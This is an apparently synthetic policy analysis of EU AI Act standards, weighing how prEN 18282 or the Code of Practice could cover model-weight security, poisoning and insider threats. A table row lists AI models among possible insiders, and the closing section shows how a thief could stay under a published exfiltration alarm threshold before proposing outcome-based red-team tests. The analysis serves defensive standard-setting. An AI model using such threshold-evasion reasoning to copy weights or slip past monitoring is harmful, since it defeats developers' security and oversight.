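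Developers could also refuse to supply models for high-risk systems, and the new fines give them a reason to consider it. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be free to rule out such uses in their terms, unless their own conduct shows that they knew of the use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out, but lawyers are already discussing the effect of opt-out clauses in AI contracts, including in a session at IAPP's *Europe Data Protection Congress 2025* (2025).

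Schnurr also argues that regulators should keep the high-risk duties from becoming general requirements for all suppliers of AI components. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and some of these companies would have to answer the requests. His concern is still reasonable, because a developer that found the demands excessive might stop supplying the makers of useful medical systems.

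The most plausible result is a limited norm in which developers that want customers in high-risk fields offer a security summary based on the standard's clauses on poisoning, model flaws and testing. This would give those customers better evidence than Annex XII does and encourage developers to carry out the checks.

Such a norm would probably not cover weight theft, no matter how many customers asked for one. The recruitment tool would keep working if someone stole a copy of Gemini, so the company behind the tool has little reason to ask how Google protects its backups. The people the thief might harm have no contract with Google that would let them demand better security.

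## How could the standard be extended, and what do the parties want?

The standard would need legal recognition and a good deal of new text before a model developer could rely on it to meet its duty under Article 55. There are five ways to provide some or all of this. The dates in the table are estimates, mostly based on how long the existing AI standards have taken.

| Route | Legal step | Text to write | Likely date |
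|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the standard voluntarily | None | A list matching its clauses to the Code's measures | 2027, once the final text is out |
| A revised edition with an annex for models | None for guidance; a wider Commission request for a presumption of conformity | The annex, a new scope and a new introduction | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| A separate standard for model security | A new Commission request | Everything except the AI-specific clauses | Mid-2029 to mid-2030, if the Commission asks in January 2027 |
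| Common specifications | A request that fails, then a Commission implementing act | The same content, drafted by the Commission | About 2030, or sooner if the standards bodies refuse the request |
| Keeping and updating the Code | None | Changes to Appendix 4, or guidance on it | A first review in mid-2027, on the schedule its chairs proposed |

### Citing the standard voluntarily

Google could apply the finished clauses on poisoning and confidentiality attacks to Gemini and describe the results in its Model Report, where it must already compare its security measures with relevant standards or guidance. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI gave a similar account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Adding the matching clauses of the standard to such a document would take little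 work.

The AI Office could make these citations more useful without amending anything. The Code's ninth recital, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act. The Office could, for example, issue a note accepting the ten subclauses on data and model poisoning as one way to meet the Code's objective on sabotage. This would not create a presumption of conformity, but developers would know in advance what officials would accept. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives used by companies that have not signed, so the note could matter to them too.

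However, citing the standard cannot fill its gaps. A developer could write ten pages about prompt injection and poisoning but only one paragraph about the servers that hold the model's weights.

### A revised edition with an annex for models

The emergency measures of October 2025 may allow work on a second edition to start early. Comments on a standard that skips the formal vote are carried over to the next version, which CEN-CENELEC say JTC 21 will start preparing immediately after publication. If a national body asked for coverage of models in the summer of 2026, its proposal could then be discussed in 2027.

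It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will go to a vote, since no enquiry result is public. In its catalogue, CEN allowed about eight months between the start of the enquiry and publication, which leaves little room for a vote. It allowed 15 months for EN 18286, the quality management standard. But the catalogue date for EN 18286 proved wrong by months, so the schedule is only weak evidence that there will be no vote. If there is one, the working group will have to deal with the comments beforehand, and there will be less pressure for a quick second edition.

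The annex could be informative or normative. An informative annex would explain how to apply each clause to a model. CEN and CENELEC could write it without a new request from the Commission, but it would only be guidance. A normative annex could contain requirements, but the Commission would have to widen its request before these could support a presumption of conformity with Article 55.

CEN and CENELEC would also have to rewrite the scope, which mentions only high-risk systems, and the introduction, which excludes conventional security. The extended standard might be awkward to use, because the company behind the recruitment tool would have to buy a document with a long annex on guarding data centres and work out which parts apply to it.

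Assuming the first edition comes out in spring 2027, the new edition would take legal effect in autumn 2028 if drafting the annex took six months and the remaining steps took as long as they did for EN 18286. It would take effect in late 2029 if the revision took as long as the first edition seems likely to take.

### The dispute over the faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC aimed to use the emergency measures to have the main AI standards available by the end of 2026. They describe the small drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, as exceptional and temporary. They stress that the working groups still receive each draft for final comments and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

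The Commission supported the change. At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, its officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*.

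Their request matters for any annex on models, because a small group chosen for its knowledge of high-risk systems may not include anyone who has protected a training cluster. The people most likely to notice a mistake would then have little time to correct it.

The Commission can catch some mistakes itself. In late 2025 it reviewed the working draft of the cybersecurity standard and listed the improvements it needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC calls a comprehensive redraft, and the enquiry opened about five months later. The Commission also said it would assess all the requested standards before their enquiries, so prEN 18282 seems less likely to be rejected completely at the last stage than it was a year earlier.

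### Which texts could fill the gaps?

A normative annex and a separate standard would need much the same additions. Five existing texts contain most of the raw material.

- Appendix 4 of the Code lists objectives and measures for protecting weights, dealing with insiders and testing security. It is the most direct source, but drafters would have to turn phrases such as "as appropriate" into requirements that a tester can check.
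- RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The attackers at the third level closely resemble the Code's ten professionals. Those at the next two are state operations with about 100 people and 10 million dollars, and about 1,000 people and 1 billion dollars. The Code has no such figures for intelligence services.
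- ISO/IEC 27001 specifies how an organisation should select, run and review its security controls, so it could cover conventional security. But each organisation decides which parts of its business to include, and a developer could leave out its training cluster.
- EN 304 223 comes from ETSI, the third official European standards body, and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. According to IoT Insider, it has 13 principles covering five phases, from design to end of life. One of these principles concerns infrastructure, which prEN 18282 leaves out. But a baseline for AI developers in general is unlikely to stop ten professionals.
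- ISO/IEC 27090 explains threats specific to AI and how to detect and reduce them. As guidance, it would help drafters describe attacks on models but not set requirements.

ISO/IEC 27001 also needs some adaptation for AI. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argued in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, that general standards like this can reduce some of the risks to AI if there is specific guidance on applying them. The European Commission may want more than guidance. It says it has already rejected a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because that standard is based on a different understanding of risk. ISO/IEC 27001 also starts from the organisation's own objectives, so it could leave out harm to outsiders.

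| Missing module | Possible sources | What drafters would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to withstand | The Code's Measure 6.1, RAND | Which security level goes with which capabilities |
| Protection of the weights | Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 of the Code, RAND | How to test it, for example with a simulated theft |
| Conventional security | Appendix 4.1 of the Code, ISO/IEC 27001, EN 304 223 | A fixed scope that includes every machine holding weights |
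| Insiders, including models | Appendix 4.4 of the Code, RAND | Who must approve changes to the training code |
| Integrity of very large datasets | Clauses 10.1 and 10.2 of prEN 18282, ISO/IEC 27090 | Which checks are feasible and how well they must work |
| Independent checks | Appendix 4.5 of the Code | When an outside review is compulsory |
| Start and end of protection | Commitment 6 of the Code | What happens during training and after a theft |

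The module on datasets would probably be the hardest to write. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards did not seem to address the traceability of data and AI components (records of where they came from and who changed them). The poisoning clauses of prEN 18282 may partly fill this gap, but only their headings are public.

### A separate standard for model security

The Commission could instead request a new standard for Article 55(1)(d). This would leave the high-risk standard unchanged, so the recruitment company would not be affected. The drafters could reuse the AI-specific clauses and add the missing modules.

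But if the new request kept the current rule on references to other standards, they could not refer to those clauses. They would have to copy the useful parts of prEN 18282 into the new document and adapt them.

JTC 21 could share the work with two other committees. JTC 13, the CEN and CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and data protection, mainly turns international security standards into European ones. ETSI has a committee on securing AI, which produced EN 304 223. The Commission can address a request to any or all of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and a joint project could combine the committees' knowledge of AI and of ordinary computer security.

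Work on prEN 18282 began in October 2024. If the standard takes legal effect in April 2027, it will have taken about 30 months. For EN 18286, 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and publication in the Official Journal. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose AI models in January 2027 and it took between 30 and 41 months, it would take effect between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

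The Commission does not seem to plan to request a standard that soon. Its decision to test the Code first could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, Bertuzzi reported in November 2025. That date looks optimistic, because at the same pace a request in January 2028 would produce a standard between mid-2030 and mid-2031.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the 2024 Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own substitute for a harmonised standard, for systemic-risk models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission would have to consult experts and then put the text to a vote by member states' representatives.

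Article 41 allows common specifications only as a fallback. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed because the standards bodies refused it, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. There must also be no suitable standard on the way. Since the Commission has never requested a standard for general-purpose AI models, it cannot use Article 41 for them yet.

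Common specifications would therefore begin with the same request as a separate standard. The Commission's first request for high-risk standards allowed just under two years to deliver them. With a similar deadline, a standard requested in January 2027 would not be late until about the end of 2028, and the Commission would then need time to write and adopt its own text. The process would be much quicker if CEN, CENELEC and ETSI all refused the request, because they have to answer within a month.

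The European Commission has shown little interest in common specifications even for high-risk systems, where the standards are already late. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans for common specifications and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was preparing non-binding guidelines for companies to use in the meantime, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines are faster to produce, but following them does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

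The one shortcut is Article 56(9) of the 2024 Act, which lets the Commission adopt common rules for model providers, without a failed standardisation request, if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate. But the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025 and now directs every provider to it. It would have to reverse that judgment to use Article 56(9).

### Keeping the Code and updating it

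In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, as well as emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027, probably soon after prEN 18282 is finished. Article 56(8) of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes "in light of emerging standards".

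Drafters reviewing the Code could borrow from the standard where the Code lacks detail. They might replace its single measure on checking training data with the standard's best subclauses on poisoning, and add the defences against distillation from clause 10.4. They could also fix the Code's own gaps, such as the lack of a rule on who approves changes to the training code.

Speed is the main attraction, as the chairs finished the whole chapter in nine months, including several rounds of comments. Guidance can be even quicker because nobody has to negotiate it. One example is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a report on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities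 and a checklist. A similar report on Commitment 6 could describe a good defence against ten professionals.

Even a better Code would be voluntary and give no presumption of conformity. Developers might refuse to sign a stricter version. The AI Office would then have to decide whether a company that followed the 2025 text was still doing enough.

### What do the parties want?

When the Commission published the final version of the Code, it promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that comply in other ways would get, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Testing the Code first would also help a future standard, because its drafters could see which measures had worked.

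Model developers disagree about the Code, but none appears to have publicly asked for prEN 18282 to cover models. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). A harmonised standard should in theory suit Meta better, because the standard's annex has to link each clause to a legal requirement and the presumption of conformity removes some of the uncertainty. But a company that dislikes the Code's demands may prefer no detailed text at all.

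Standards experts mostly argue about procedure and readiness. The project leaders who objected to the faster process want consensus restored. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI and co-wrote the 2023 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, is more confident about what standards can do. IoT Insider quotes him as saying that EN 304 223 gives organisations "full confidence" in the resilience of their AI systems, which is a generous claim for a baseline standard.

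Civil society groups are more concerned about who writes the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that standards need industry's technical knowledge, and cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients.

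In November 2026, the Ombudsman called for more openness but closed the case without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

Other groups care most about clear requirements. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, argued for them throughout the work on EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. GovAI, a research organisation, argues that for biological risks, the current rules leave developers so much discretion that officials struggle to compare their evaluations. Security Goals are also hard to compare, since each signatory writes its own. However, GovAI's recommendations are meant to improve assessment and reporting, and a new standard is only one possible way to make security reports comparable.

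### Is consensus too slow?

The dates above support this objection. The Code took nine months, while the quickest plausible model standard would take more than two years.

The value of a standard also depends on how many companies need it. Harmonised standards save a lot of work when thousands of manufacturers have to meet the same rule. The Code's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, and the AI Office can examine that many individually, even with a small staff. But the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged, case-by-case review would become much harder and a standard much more valuable.

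### Does AI change too fast?

This objection is stronger against the existing clauses than against the missing ones. Attackers keep finding new prompt injections, and researchers still disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Bezombes and colleagues warned in 2023 that some aspects of AI security were still being researched and might not be mature enough to standardise fully.

Protecting a file is a much older problem. Encryption, access lists, background checks and locked doors will still be useful when today's models are obsolete. A standard could cover these in detail and leave the newest AI-specific attacks to the Code, which is roughly the reverse of how the two divide the work now. The most demanding defences are an exception, since RAND's report treats its highest level of security as out of reach without years of further research.

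### Is this the wrong kind of committee?

The European Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards reflects their origin in product law. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Requirements for background checks on engineers or guards at data centres would not meet this criterion, because they don't concern the design or properties of a model such as Gemini.

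The criterion cannot be absolute, because the Commission accepted EN 18286, which concerns how companies organise their work. That standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which explicitly requires a quality management system. Article 55(1)(d) mentions only the model and its physical infrastructure, but protecting either requires controlling who has access. A new request could state this explicitly, which would settle the matter before drafting began.

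Expertise is a harder problem. JTC 21 already has too little of it for high-risk systems, and a handful of developers have much of the practical knowledge about guarding valuable model weights. If those developers sent engineers to the committee, the standard would be better informed, but Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint would also become more convincing.

### Would a public standard help thieves?

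CEN and CENELEC could not keep a finished standard secret, so attackers could read its requirements as easily as developers could. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing approved harmonised standards, as noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

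Most of the content would not help attackers. The Code is public too, and knowing that a developer encrypts its weights does not give a thief the key. But exact alarm settings could help. If a standard required an alert whenever more than 10 gigabytes a day left the storage machines, a thief could take nine gigabytes a day and have the whole two-terabyte model from the earlier example in about 222 days without setting off the alarm.

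Leaving out all the numbers would also make it harder to meet the Commission's checklist, which includes reproducible tests and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Drafters could address this by specifying the result a test must produce. For example, a red team could try to slowly copy a dummy file out of the developer's systems, and the developer would pass if it noticed before a tenth of the file had been copied. The developer could choose its own alarm settings and report them only to the AI Office, which has to keep them confidential.
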